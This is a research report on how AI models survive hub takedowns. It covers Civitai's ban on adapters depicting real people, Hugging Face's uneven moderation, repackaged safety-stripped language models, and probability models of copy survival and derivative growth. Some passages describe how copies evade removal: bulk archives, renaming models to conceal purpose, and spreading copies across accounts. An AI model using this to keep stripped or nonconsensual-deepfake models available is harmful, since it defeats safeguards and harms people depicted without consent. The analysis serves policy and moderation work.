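Developers have also withdrawn models they had published openly, as Microsoft did with WizardLM-2 and Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. These withdrawals could be more informative than the leak because both models had an official repository from which to start counting copies. However, no study appears to have counted copies of either model before and after its withdrawal.

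### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai, a website for sharing models that generate images, had 12 to 13 million monthly visitors in November 2024 (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026, *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*). Many of its models were adapters that make an image generator depict a particular person, often a female celebrity, and people used them to create sexual images without that person's consent. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that 33,804 of 221,304 items surveyed on the site (15%) imitated real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports nearly 35,000 such models, downloaded almost 15 million times.

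Civitai acted under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that it first stopped people from earning money with content that depicted real people and made this content harder to find. In May 2025 it banned models made to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the company also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe.

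Users started copying models before Civitai deleted them. They began to organise an archive earlier in May, when Civitai indicated that it would have to change its policies, and worked faster once it announced the ban. Civitai gave the original uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models, which also gave the archivists time to save models that nobody else had kept.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 banned models of real people. By July, within two months, about one in ten had reappeared on the largest hub, Hugging Face, which hosted over 5,000 of them according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The reporter started from a list of deleted models compiled by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich.

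That share is rough because both numbers are minimums. The reporter may have missed copies, the volunteers were still uploading, and other websites may have had models that Hugging Face did not. The 5,000 made the headline, while the other 45,000 or so received much less attention. Reports about takedowns tend to have this bias because journalists can find and describe surviving copies but not models that have disappeared.

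### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether it would moderate the copies. Its content policy prohibited sexual content created without explicit consent but did not explicitly prohibit models that imitate real people. An adapter that reproduces someone's face can also make harmless pictures, so the company would have had to judge each model by its purpose.

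The models were still online more than a week later, when Transformer published *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A Hugging Face spokesperson said the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any they found. Transformer sent the company a list of web addresses. By 24 July, Hugging Face had removed only some of the models on the list and had not banned the main uploaders, who still had many similar models online.

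Hugging Face has been inconsistent in other cases too. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes how the company took down several models that imitated the Chinese president singing. A co-founder removed one of them, but very similar models of Joe Biden stayed up.

Enforcement still had gaps a year after the Civitai ban. In June 2026, the non-profit AI Forensics asked the nine most popular image-editing applications on Hugging Face to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven did so, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. The test covered applications that run on the hub rather than the models copied from Civitai, but it suggests that the hub still relied heavily on others to find prohibited material.

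The low deletion rate for ordinary repositories may therefore apply to many prohibited ones too. A copy can stay on a hub for a long time simply because nobody has reported it.

### Deleted models in 2026

Two 2026 studies found many image models still available after their original hub had deleted them. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) covers 23,947 image models from eight hubs, one of which is an archive that lists models from other hubs. All the models advertised a use that at least one of the hubs restricts, most often sexual images, followed by copyright infringement. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) uses posts collected over 41 days in early 2026 from an anonymous forum where people request sexual images of real people. The posts include links to models for making these images.

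Their results are easy to mistake for survival rates:

| Source | Models counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 404 Media | Models that Civitai deleted in 2025 | About 10% were on Hugging Face by July |
| Wang and colleagues | 8,318 models listed by the archive | The original hub had removed 12% (997) |
| Cui and colleagues | Sexual image models that forum users shared through an archive | The original hub had deleted 63% at least once |

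Only the 10% figure comes from a study that started with models a hub had deleted. The other two studies started with models people could still get, so they miss deleted models with no surviving copy. The 997 models could be nearly all of those Civitai removed or only a small fraction. The forum figure is probably higher than the archive figure because people have more reason to share an archive link when the original page is gone.

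Wang and colleagues also report that 41% of their models are copies from other hubs. That figure includes the archive's 8,318 listings, which are all copies by definition and which the study counts as separate models, so it is not the share of models that have a backup. Of the 15,629 models on the other seven hubs, 1,442, or about 9%, are labelled as copies from elsewhere. Any unlabelled copies would raise that share.

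On 23 April 2025, a month before the ban on depicting real people, Civitai tightened its content rules. The next day, the archive gained more copies of Civitai models than it usually gained in a month. Such a large increase in one day looks more like a few people copying in bulk than many developers switching platforms at once, although Wang and colleagues suggest that developers may have switched because of the new policy.

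New uploads of these models to Civitai hardly changed, with 451 in April and 446 in May. These counts may understate any effect of the stricter rules on supply, because they include only models that were still on the site when the researchers collected them, up to May 2026. If Civitai deleted some of April's uploads when it introduced the ban, they are missing from the 451, and the true fall could have been larger.

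### A few large archives

The surviving copies depend on relatively few people. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 copied files to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to 424 accounts. About a third of these repositories held more than 100 model files each.

A large repository protects obscure models from disappearing, much as bundling protects obscure files in BitTorrent. Unlike a bundle, it doesn't need popular files to attract people, because one archivist can save thousands of models without deciding whether anybody wants them.

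However, the hub can delete the whole collection at once. Duplicates reduce this risk, and Wang and colleagues found two repositories with an identical set of 9,982 files. But both were on Hugging Face, which could remove them with a single decision. Several copies on one website protect better against one uploader's mistake or change of mind than against a change in the website's policy.

Four developers added politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the descriptions of 12 models, hoping that hubs with strict moderation would remove unauthorised copies. This is rare, but it shows that the maker of a prohibited model may sometimes welcome the removal of copies.

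### The repackaging account that vanished

The clearest removal of safety-stripped variants happened in 2026. After 10a Labs finished collecting data in early March, one of the three largest repackaging accounts disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models. They included 936 repackaged copies of stripped models, or 11% of the copies in the study. It is unclear whether Hugging Face removed the account or its owner deleted it.

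This one event removed 7.7% of the 12,182 stripped models that 10a Labs had counted. That is about 40 times the share of ordinary repositories that Ajibode and colleagues found missing, although the two periods may differ in length. A low average rate of disappearance can be misleading because copies on the same account may vanish together, hundreds in one day after years without losses. The largest repackager made 36% of all the copies, so its departure would have a much greater effect.

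The 936 models were downstream copies, and they disappeared when the account did. 10a Labs nevertheless use the case to argue that stripped models persist, writing that the 936 "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem". People who downloaded them presumably still have the files, and the originals may still be online, but the study includes no count of either.

### Do copies persist after the original is removed?

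The main claim by 10a Labs is that deleting a stripped model from its producer's account hardly affects its availability, because other accounts have already repackaged it. The account that vanished belonged to a repackager, so its disappearance does not test this claim directly. A direct test would require listing originals that have disappeared and searching for copies of each one.

10a Labs collected the repositories only once, found an average of 2.4 copies for each original, and inferred that the models would outlast a takedown. The inference is reasonable for popular models. One had 73 repackaged copies by several accounts, so removing the original would have made little difference to anyone who wanted it. Some copies are also on a service for running models locally, which Hugging Face does not control.

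Many less popular models may have no copies. If repackagers had chosen originals at random, about 9% of the 3,471 originals, or more than 300, would have none. Copies are distributed less evenly than that, so the real number is probably higher. Deleting one of these originals could remove the only public copy on the hub.

The copies would also do little to keep stripped models available if Hugging Face decided to remove them all. Most of the copies carry the original's name or a label such as "uncensored". The researchers found them by searching for these terms, and Hugging Face could do the same. 10a Labs points out that acting against a few repackagers would affect availability more than acting against the same number of producers.

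The claim therefore seems right for well-known stripped models when a hub removes only the original. It is unproven for the typical model and probably wrong for several hundred obscure ones. The evidence from Civitai doesn't settle this, because people there copied models in response to a ban, whereas repackagers make most of their copies before anyone tries to remove the original.

### Whether takedowns reduce use

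A model can stay available after a takedown and still lose most of its users. That loss is hard to measure because the copies start with new download counts, and many share a repository, and therefore a download count, with hundreds of other models. Nobody seems to have compared downloads of the same models before and after the Civitai ban.

There are good reasons to expect a fall. Millions of people visited Civitai each month, while the group that organised the archive had hundreds of members. Civitai also had a market where users offered payment for models and images. Ghosh and colleagues found 4,847 such requests between October 2023 and January 2025, of which 323 asked for depictions of real people. Copying a model to another website preserves the file but doesn't bring the audience or the market. 404 Media predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the production of such images,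 at least temporarily.

Models of real people also seem to have become harder to find. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* found 33,804 on Civitai alone in 2025, while Wang and colleagues found 935 across eight hubs a year later. The two studies used very different methods, and the later one relied on a keyword search, which finds only models whose pages openly state their purpose. But the difference is so large that the ban probably explains part of it.

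Other evidence suggests that determined users adapted. On the forum that Cui and colleagues studied, people were still sharing hundreds of deleted models eight months after the ban, and some of the images there appear to come from models of this kind. Sellers can also sell custom models without using a hub's own market. Wang and colleagues found one operation that took orders through an online form and displayed 914 completed commissions.

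Newer technology may also have made the deleted models less important. Training an adapter to depict a particular person typically takes about 20 photographs, but some recent image and video generators need only one. Over half of the sexual images and videos that Cui and colleagues identified depicted people who were not celebrities, for whom a ready-made adapter would rarely exist. A takedown could therefore make a set of models hard to find and still do little to reduce the harm, because users have switched to better tools.

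### What happened when a whole website closed

Researchers have measured activity more carefully after a website closed than after models were removed. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studies a large site for sexual deepfakes that shut down on 5 May 2025, after a company it depended on withdrew service. The US House of Representatives had passed a bill against publishing such images a week earlier, so the study estimates the combined effect of the two events.

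They looked at three other websites where people share or request deepfakes. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they combined the activity in unrelated sections of each website, such as ordinary pornography, so that the mixture closely followed the deepfake section before the law passed. They then compared the two for 23 weeks:

| Section | Extra posts per week | Extra new contributors per week |
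|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes on the first website | 737 | 111 |
| AI-generated images on the second website | 103 | 11 |
| Requests on an anonymous forum | 3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous |

Two other sections of the second website, for fakes and for celebrities, showed no significant change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the law moved activity elsewhere without suppressing it.

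The increases are convincing, but their cause is less certain. Activity on the first website began to rise in mid-March, several weeks before either event. Better image generators could also have attracted people to the deepfake sections without affecting the ordinary ones, in which case the comparison would overstate the closure's effect. People who moved from the closed site are unlikely to account for all of the growth. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts on that site over its lifetime, and at 737 extra posts a week, the first website would match that in about 15 months.

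The study also counts only people who post. Viewers may be less willing to search for a new website, so the audience could have shrunk while posting increased.

Earlier closures had mixed results. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research that found that after two sex-advertising websites closed in 2018, advertisements and visitors increased on foreign websites within months. Studies of extremist forums and illegal online markets found similar shifts. However, some social media bans reduced activity and abuse on the platforms that imposed them. The deepfake site that closed in 2025 had opened a week after Reddit banned its main forum for deepfakes.

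## A survival model for copies on model hubs

No published study seems to have modelled how long copies of an AI model survive on hubs. Standard results from probability theory and research on data storage are enough to build a simple survival model, but nobody has fitted it to hub data, and most of its rates are guesses. It is mainly useful for finding out which of those guesses affect its results.

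### Why falling demand does not kill a file on a hub

The lifespan formula for BitTorrent swarms, T = τ · ln(λ₀/γ), depends on γ, the rate at which seeds leave. A hub has no counterpart to γ, because the company's servers keep the file online whether or not anyone wants it. Menasche and colleagues note in passing that if a publisher is always online, the first busy period lasts forever. A hub is such a publisher, so the formula does not apply to a model while a hub hosts it.

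Copies on hubs disappear for other reasons. An uploader may delete a repository or close an account. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary of the hub's rules, Hugging Face can also remove content, terminate accounts and extend its moderation to new types of content.

Storage rules seem to be the only link between low demand and removal, and the link is weak. In a post about Hugging Face's policy, julien-c (2024) described public storage as free and, barring "blatant abuse", unlimited. Under Hugging Face's *Storage limits*, free accounts now get only "best-effort" public storage, and the company asks that large uploads be useful to others, as measured, for instance, by likes or downloads. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), paid add-ons for public storage date from 26 February 2026. The rules do not mention automatically deleting models that nobody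 downloads.

Storage costs fall mainly on repackagers, because bulk compressed copies count towards an account's quota. One of the three largest repackaging accounts has more than 26,000 models. If each were a single file of 4.9 gigabytes, they would take up about 127 terabytes, which would cost roughly $1,300 a month at the lowest listed price for public storage. The company may well charge such an account less or nothing. But if it enforced the quota strictly, a few very large collections would be at risk at the same time.

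### Separate copies and shared accounts

Suppose each public copy has a 30% chance of disappearing within a year, which is probably high for ordinary repositories. If three copies disappear independently and nobody makes new ones, the chance that all three are gone after a year is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If one account holds all three and they disappear only if that account closes, the chance is 30%. If they are split between two accounts that close independently, it is 9%.

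The number that matters is therefore the number of separate accounts, not the number of files. Over longer periods, additional accounts help less and less:

| Copies on separate accounts | All gone within a year | At least one left after five years | Average time until the last one goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 17% | 2.8 years |
| 3 | 2.7% | 42% | 5.1 years |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 84% | 8.2 years |
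| 73 | Practically never | Over 99.9% | 13.7 years |

The most copied stripped model that 10a Labs describe had 73 repackaged copies. On these assumptions, 73 copies would last less than five times as long as one, because the average survival time grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, much as a swarm's lifespan grows with the logarithm of initial demand. *A Large Scale Analysis of Unreliable Stochastic Networks* (2016) gives a similar result for files on servers that fail independently. Without new copies, the chance that any of d copies survives to a distant time t is about d · e^(−μt), where μ is the failure rate.

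Engineers who preserve digital archives have long warned against assuming that copies fail independently. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues cite a log of faults in a collection of 368 disks, where a single power cut caused 22% of machine restarts. In their own example, two mirrored disks have a 0.8% chance of losing data within 50 years if they fail independently. If one failure makes the other disk fail ten times sooner, the chance rises to 7.8%.

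Baker and colleagues recommend placing copies under different administrators and organisations. Copies on a model hub may have different uploaders, but one company can delete them all. Some copies may also share an uploader. After Civitai banned models of real people, Transformer found that a few Hugging Face users appeared to have uploaded much of the deleted collection.

### When people keep making new copies

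New copies can replace those that disappear. In the simplest model, each public copy leads to new ones at the re-upload rate r and disappears at the removal rate h. This is a linear birth–death process, and the probability that all copies eventually disappear is easy to derive.

Let q be the chance that a single copy and everything copied from it eventually disappear. The first event is a removal with probability h/(r + h), which ends the line. Otherwise someone makes a second copy, and two independent lines then have to die out, which happens with probability q². So:

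q = h/(r + h) + q² · r/(r + h)

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = h/r. If the re-upload rate r is no greater than the removal rate h, the line is certain to die out. If r is greater, the chance of dying out is h/r starting from one copy and (h/r)ⁿ starting from n copies. With three copies and a re-upload rate twice the removal rate, that chance is (1/2)³, or 12.5%.

"Certain to die out" can still mean decades. *On a fractional linear birth–death process* (2011) includes a formula for the chance that one copy's line has died out by time t:

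p(t) = h(e^((r−h)t) − 1) / (r · e^((r−h)t) − h)

For three copies, the chance that all their lines have died out is p(t)³. A yearly removal chance of 30% corresponds to h = 0.357 per year, which gives these chances that at least one copy is left:

| Re-upload rate | After five years | After ten years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 8% | 0% |
| Equal to the removal rate | 74% | 52% | 0% |
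| Twice the removal rate | 91% | 88% | 87.5% |

When re-uploading is twice as fast as removal, a family of copies is most at risk of dying out early on. One that survives its first few years has usually grown too large to die out by chance.

Chun, Dabek and colleagues (2006) reached a related conclusion about storing files on volunteers' computers in *Efficient Replica Maintenance for Distributed Storage Systems*. A system has to create copies faster than it loses them. Starting with more copies protects it against a burst of losses but cannot make up for losing copies faster than it creates them on average.

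But re-uploading on hubs probably does not grow in proportion to the number of copies, because a repackager usually converts a model once, whether two or twenty copies already exist. It may be more realistic to assume a fixed number of new copies per year, as Chun and colleagues do in a simplified version of their model. The average number of copies then settles at the number made per year divided by the removal rate. One new copy a year would maintain an average of 2.8.

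If copies are re-uploaded at a fixed rate, the swarm's busy-period formula also applies here, with uploads in place of arriving users and a copy's time on the hub in place of a user's stay. Starting from one copy, with one upload a year and an average copy life of 2.8 years, the model stays available for an average of (e^2.8 − 1)/1, or about 15 years. Two uploads a year would raise this to well over a century. Neither figure is a realistic forecast, because repackagers soon move on to newer models. More likely, many copies appear in the first weeks and hardly any after that, in which case the table without re-uploading gives the better estimate.

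### Bans that remove every copy at once

A hub-wide ban can remove all copies at once, no matter how many accounts hold them. *Invasion rate versus diversity in population dynamics with catastrophes* (2020) models such events by multiplying the chance that a population would survive without catastrophes by the chance that no catastrophe has occurred.

If a hub has a 10% chance each year of finding and deleting every copy of a variant, a variant with three separate copies has a 12.4% chance of vanishing within a year, up from 2.7% without that risk. With either ten or 73 copies, the chance is 10.0%. The chance of escaping such a deletion for five years is 59%, so adding copies on that hub cannot raise five-year survival above that.

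Fast re-uploading does not change this limit either. *Unified representation of formulas for single birth processes* (2014) gives an example with catastrophes where the time to extinction depends on neither the birth rate nor the starting number. If a model has a 10% yearly risk of a complete ban, the average time until the ban is about nine and a half years, however many copies exist.

Several pressures could lead to such a ban. Brandstätter (2026), in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*, reports that the European Commission is examining findings about tools on the hub and has pointed to its powers under two EU laws. A new owner may also change the rules, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, argues that Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes the hub's handling of uncensored models more pressing. Copies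 on a second hub would help if the companies running the two hubs decided separately, but less if both were responding to the same law or payment company.

Bans may miss many copies. According to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as stripped in July 2026. It removed one marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained. Laws can be just as slow to take effect, though the evidence here concerns online services rather than downloadable models. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the biggest "nudifier" websites, which undress people in photographs, were still online on the day the ban began to apply.

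The number of copies matters again if a ban is incomplete. Suppose moderators find each copy with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. They would remove every copy 73% of the time if there were three, 35% of the time if there were ten, and almost never if there were 73. But the chances would not be independent if moderators searched for words such as "uncensored", because they would find or miss many copies for the same reason. 404 Media found that people who re-uploaded Civitai's banned models gave them names such as "Test model", which conceal their purpose. Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models included Civitai's digital fingerprint for each file, which identifies an exact copy whatever its name. A hub that checked fingerprints as well as names would miss fewer copies, although a converted or newly compressed file has a different fingerprint.

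### Private copies as a reserve

A model may still exist on many private disks after its last public copy is gone. Chun and colleagues distinguish durability, meaning that a copy exists somewhere, from availability, meaning that people can get it. In a year of records from about 600 PlanetLab computers, they counted 21,255 temporary failures and 219 that lost a disk's contents, so about 99% of the failures left the data intact.

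People with private copies of a model are like the offline seeds that Kaune and colleagues saw returning to torrents, except that no program puts their copies back online automatically. Assume that 500 people keep a variant and that, once no public copy remains, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of re-uploading it. A public copy would then return after two years on average. If that copy lasts 2.8 years, as in the earlier example, and the cycle repeats, the variant is publicly available 58% of the time. If moderators instead delete each re-upload after a month on average, it is available only 4% of the time. Continued enforcement can therefore reduce availability much more than the first deletion alone, even if the private copies remain.

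The only rough check on the rate of return comes from the Civitai ban, after which about one in ten deleted models was back on Hugging Face within two months. If a tenth of the models still missing had returned every two months, nearly half would have been back within a year. There is little reason to expect such a steady rate, because a few archivists uploaded most of the returned models in bulk. Returns of this kind depend less on how many people hold private copies than on whether one of them runs an archive.

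If hubs permanently removed a model, people could share it through BitTorrent, and the swarm formulas would apply again. If one new person a day wants an old variant and seeds stay for four hours, arrivals are too rare for the lifespan formula to give a positive number, so the swarm would depend entirely on committed uploaders. In the simplest version of the model by Menasche and colleagues, someone who comes online at random, once a week on average and for a day each time, keeps a file available about 13% of the time. Ten such people would keep it available 76% of the time, which is still less than a hub can achieve by keeping one repository online.

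### Why the average number of copies is misleading

The average of 2.4 repackaged copies per stripped original overstates how safe the typical model is from disappearing. Without one heavily copied producer, the average for the other 3,279 originals is about 1.94, and some of them have no copies.

10a Labs do not report how many copies each model has, so the effect depends on an assumed distribution. The following figures use a 30% yearly removal chance and treat every copy as independent:

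| How copies are distributed among the 3,279 originals | Originals without a copy | Average chance that a model vanishes within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly, with 1.94 each | None | 2.9% |
| At random | 14%, or about 470 | 7.7% |
| Very unevenly (a geometric distribution) | 34%, or about 1,100 | 12.7% |

The average number of copies is the same in all three rows, but the chance of loss more than quadruples. Most of the losses in the last row are models without a copy, because each of them has a 30% chance of being lost no matter how many copies the popular models have.

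The uneven distribution is probably the most realistic, since one model had 73 copies. Losses would also be more closely linked than the table assumes, because three accounts made over half of all the copies. But 10a Labs did not count copies on other hubs, in private repositories or on self-hosted servers, so some originals that seem to have no backup may have one there.

### Which guess matters most

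Take three copies on separate accounts, a 30% yearly chance of removal for each, a 10% yearly chance of a complete ban and no re-uploading. The chance that any public copy is left after five years is 25%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change | Chance that a copy is left after five years |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| All three copies on one account | 10% |
| Ten copies on separate accounts | 50% |
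| Re-uploading at twice the removal rate | 54% |
| Yearly chance of a ban: 1% | 40% |
| Yearly chance of a ban: 30% | 7% |
| Yearly chance of removal for each copy: 2% | 59% |
| Yearly chance of removal for each copy: 60% | 2% |

The removal rate for individual copies has the largest effect, mainly because there is so little evidence that both 2% and 60% are worth considering. The closest thing to a measurement is Ajibode and colleagues' count of missing repositories, which implies a rate of at most about 2% a year if their study lasted a month or more. The sudden loss of 936 copies from one account suggests that stripped variants may disappear faster. Wu and colleagues listed all of the hub's public models in February 2026, and comparing that list with a later one would replace the guess with a measurement.

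If the true rate is close to 2%, five-year survival depends almost entirely on the chance of a ban. With three copies, raising the yearly chance of a ban from 1% to 30% cuts survival from 95% to 17%. With the chance of a ban at 10%, going from one copy to ten raises survival only from 53% to 59%. Past removals are little help in estimating the chance of a ban, because it depends on decisions that a company or government has not yet made.

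### Files that outlast their users

A variant can remain on a hub long after most people have stopped using it. Suppose, for illustration, that downloads halve every three months. After two years, downloads have fallen to 0.4% of their initial rate, but a single copy still has a 49% chance of being online if the yearly removal rate is 30%.

The date of a takedown therefore matters a lot. If downloads halve every three months, permanently deleting every copy after one month prevents 79% of the variant's lifetime downloads, while deleting them after a year prevents only 6%. If downloads halve once a year instead, a deletion after one year still prevents half of them. So the rate at which interest fades matters on a hub too, but it affects how many people get a file, not how long the file survives.

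Nobody seems to have published data on how downloads of a stripped variant fall over time. The most detailed evidence on how language models go out of use comes from *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026), which followed 62 models through 108,514 papers that cited them between 2019 and 2025. An AI classifier separated papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Trišović defined a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stayed above half its peak.

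Use of a model typically rose, peaked and then fell. Models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, those from 2022 after two, and those from 2023 after one and a half. Lifespan was 23% shorter with each later year of release, so a model released three years after another would be expected to last less than half as long. Release year predicted lifespan better than a model's size, its design or whether its weights were open.

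The trend is plausible, but the figures for the newest models are weak. The data end in 2025, so a model released in 2023 has at most three yearly counts, and the type of curve Trišović used fits any three points perfectly. The analysis also leaves out models whose use was still rising, which removes the longest-lived recent ones. When Trišović repeated the calculation using only models observed for longer, the trend weakened modestly.

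Scientific papers are a slow measure of interest in a model because research takes months to publish. People who download a chatbot for their own use can switch to another in an afternoon, so their interest probably fades faster. Producers also make stripped variants of new base models, which gives users a reason to abandon older ones. Users who switch may delete the old model's large files, leaving fewer privately held copies.

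A variant can stay in use after better ones appear if software has been built around it. 10a Labs describe one developer's pair of hacking tools that run on a stripped version of Mixtral, an older model from Mistral AI. An old variant also keeps its abilities when a newer one comes out. If it is already good enough for a harmful task and runs on an ordinary laptop, a fall in downloads is a poor measure of the danger from the copies people have kept.

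## Forecasting spread after a release, and how forecasts have done

When a model is released, nobody knows how many derivatives it will have, so estimating their survival requires predicting their growth first. At least two published studies have tried to forecast the growth of open models, one using fine-tunes and downloads and the other using likes. Nobody seems to have published a forecast for safety-stripped variants.

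### A growth curve borrowed from citations

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, used a formula that Wang, Song and Barabási had developed for citations of scientific papers. A much-cited paper attracts further citations until its subject grows old, and Bhandari and colleagues assume that base models gain fine-tunes in a similar way. The total number of fine-tunes t months after release is:

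c(t) = m(e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as time passes. The immediacy, μ, determines how soon it rises, with Φ reaching one half after e^μ months. The longevity, σ, determines how gradual the rise is. If μ is 1.5 and σ is 1, Φ rises from 16% to 84% between 1.6 and 12 months after release. If σ is 2, the same rise happens between 0.6 and 33 months.

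The relative fitness, λ, determines the final total, which is m(e^λ − 1). Adding one to λ multiplies that total by about 2.7. The last parameter, m, is a scale factor, which was 30 in the work on citations to reflect the typical number of references in a paper. Bhandari and colleagues set it to 1 because fine-tuning has no obvious equivalent.

The assumptions are easier to see in the growth rate, which follows from differentiating the formula:

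dc/dt = λ(c + m)f(t)

Here f(t) is the slope of Φ over time. A model gains fine-tunes at a rate proportional to the number it already has, so popular models gain them faster, but f(t) eventually falls towards zero as interest fades.

### Why early counts say so little

Suppose two base models both have μ = 1.5 and σ = 1, but the first has λ = 5 and the second has λ = 6. The second will eventually have almost three times as many derivatives, but a month after release the expected counts are 0.40 for the first and 0.49 for the second. If derivatives appear at random, the first model has a 67% chance of having none at that point, and the second has a 61% chance.

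The two are easier to tell apart after six months, but only if the forecaster already knows μ and σ. In practice all three parameters have to come from the same few counts. The last column below has a higher λ than the first, with μ and σ changed slightly to compensate:

| Time since release | λ = 5, μ = 1.5, σ = 1 | λ = 6, μ = 1.5, σ = 1 | λ = 6, μ = 1.75, σ = 1.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
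| 3 months | 4.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| 6 months | 21 | 39 | 21 |
| 24 months | 117 | 304 | 209 |
| Eventually | 147 | 402 | 402 |

The families in the first and last columns are nearly identical for the first six months, but one then grows to 147 derivatives and the other to 402. Even with perfect data from those six months, a forecaster could not have told them apart.

### How well the curve fitted

Bhandari and colleagues fitted the formula to monthly counts of fine-tunes on Hugging Face and report that it worked reasonably well for most models. But they state that it failed to fit ten of the 50 base models with the most fine-tunes. Their table lists the same parameter values for all ten, including a λ of 0.5, which would mean less than one fine-tune in total for a model like Llama 3.1 8B.

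These ten models came out between July and September 2024, five to seven months before the paper. The method therefore failed on some of the newest popular families, the ones a forecaster would most want to predict.

Another ten models have a λ above 30,000, mostly in the hundreds of thousands. A version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, has a λ of 294,605, which implies an eventual number of fine-tunes with almost 128,000 digits. Values like this usually mean that the data did not determine the parameter and the fitting program drifted to an arbitrary value.

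The remaining 30 look more sensible, but in 18 of them the final total would exceed the 2.67 million models of all kinds on the hub in February 2026. Even after one year, the formula gives about 6.4 million fine-tunes with the published values for Alibaba's Qwen1.5-0.5B, whereas Laufer and colleagues later found 191,072 fine-tunes of all models combined. The fitted curves in the paper seem to follow the data much more closely, so the table may use a different scale from the formula. Either way, nobody could make a forecast from the published values.

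Bhandari and colleagues fitted each curve to all the counts they had, without holding back the later months to see whether the earlier ones predicted them. Even a good fit would not have shown that the curves could forecast spread, because a flexible curve with three parameters can follow many past trajectories and still be useless for predicting the next one.

### The forecast of 1.3 billion downloads

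The paper makes one forecast that can be checked. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out on 20 January 2025. Bhandari and colleagues used 20 days of download counts to forecast that the model would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of release, or by early April.

It had 24.8 million downloads on 23 May 2026, according to Lambert and Brand, so the forecast was at least 52 times too high even with more than a year's extra time. All of DeepSeek's models together had 128.2 million downloads in January 2026. Lambert and Brand track roughly 1,500 leading language models from every country, which had a combined 339 million downloads in March 2025. The Chinese models among them reached 1.15 billion only in March 2026.

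Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from their data for the months before July 2025, which may have excluded some genuine downloads of DeepSeek-R1, but hardly 98% of them. A separate dataset supports this: Longpre and colleagues attribute 2.8% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025 to DeepSeek-R1. They counted 2.2 billion downloads for all models since 2020, so DeepSeek-R1 had at most about 62 million.

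Errors of this size are easy to make because the parameters are in the formula's exponent. λΦ has to be about 21.0 to produce 1.3 billion and about 17.0 to produce 24.8 million, so an error of less than 25% in the exponent can account for the difference.

Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their curve does not fit downloads well. They blame missing data, because they began recording daily totals in September 2024, after most of the models were released. Missing data doesn't explain the forecast for DeepSeek-R1, which came out four months after recording began.

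### Three curves for the same family

The citation curve is one of several shapes that growth might take. In the swarm model of Guo and colleagues, arrivals fall exponentially from the first day. In the Bass model, a standard description of how people take up new products, growth starts slowly, speeds up as people copy each other, and stops when hardly anyone is left to join. If N people out of an eventual M have adopted the product, the growth rate is:

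dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

The parameter p measures how readily people adopt the product on their own, and q how strongly they imitate others.

The three models can be compared by making them agree on the outcome. In the following example, each family ends up with 147 derivatives and reaches half that number after about 13 months:

| Curve | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
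| Exponential decay (τ = 19.3 months) | 7 | 39 | 105 |
| Citation curve (λ = 5, μ = 1.5, σ = 1) | 0.4 | 21 | 117 |
| Bass model (p = 0.011, q = 0.22) | 1.8 | 18 | 136 |

The largest relative difference is in the first month, when exponential decay predicts 18 times as many derivatives as the citation curve. By month 24, almost all derivatives have appeared under the Bass model, while a fifth or more are still to come under the other two.

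Public data suggest that derivatives spread slowly at first. Laufer and colleagues found S-shaped growth in the ten largest family trees, which rules out exponential decay from the first day for those families. This finding can't distinguish between the Bass model and the citation curve, since both are S-shaped, and nobody seems to have fitted both models to the same families.

Downloads usually start slowly as well. Lambert and Brand give download totals at fixed times after release for 14 recent models, and 11 of these had more downloads in their second week than in their first. At a steady download rate, a model's 90-day total would be three times its 30-day total. Of the ten models with both figures, five had 90-day totals between 3.8 and 7.4 times as high. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had 10.3 million downloads in its first 90 days and 11.2 million in the next 90.

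Part of this growth may come from automated tests and other software rather than people. The 14 models are also well-known releases that Lambert and Brand chose as examples, so less popular models may show a different pattern.

Demand eventually falls, but at very different speeds. Kimi K2 Thinking had 385,000 downloads in its first month. In March 2026, when the model was four months old, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* collection listed 220,000 downloads for the past month. The original Kimi K2 chat model, then eight months old, still had 96,300 a month, but an updated version from September 2025 had only 20,800.

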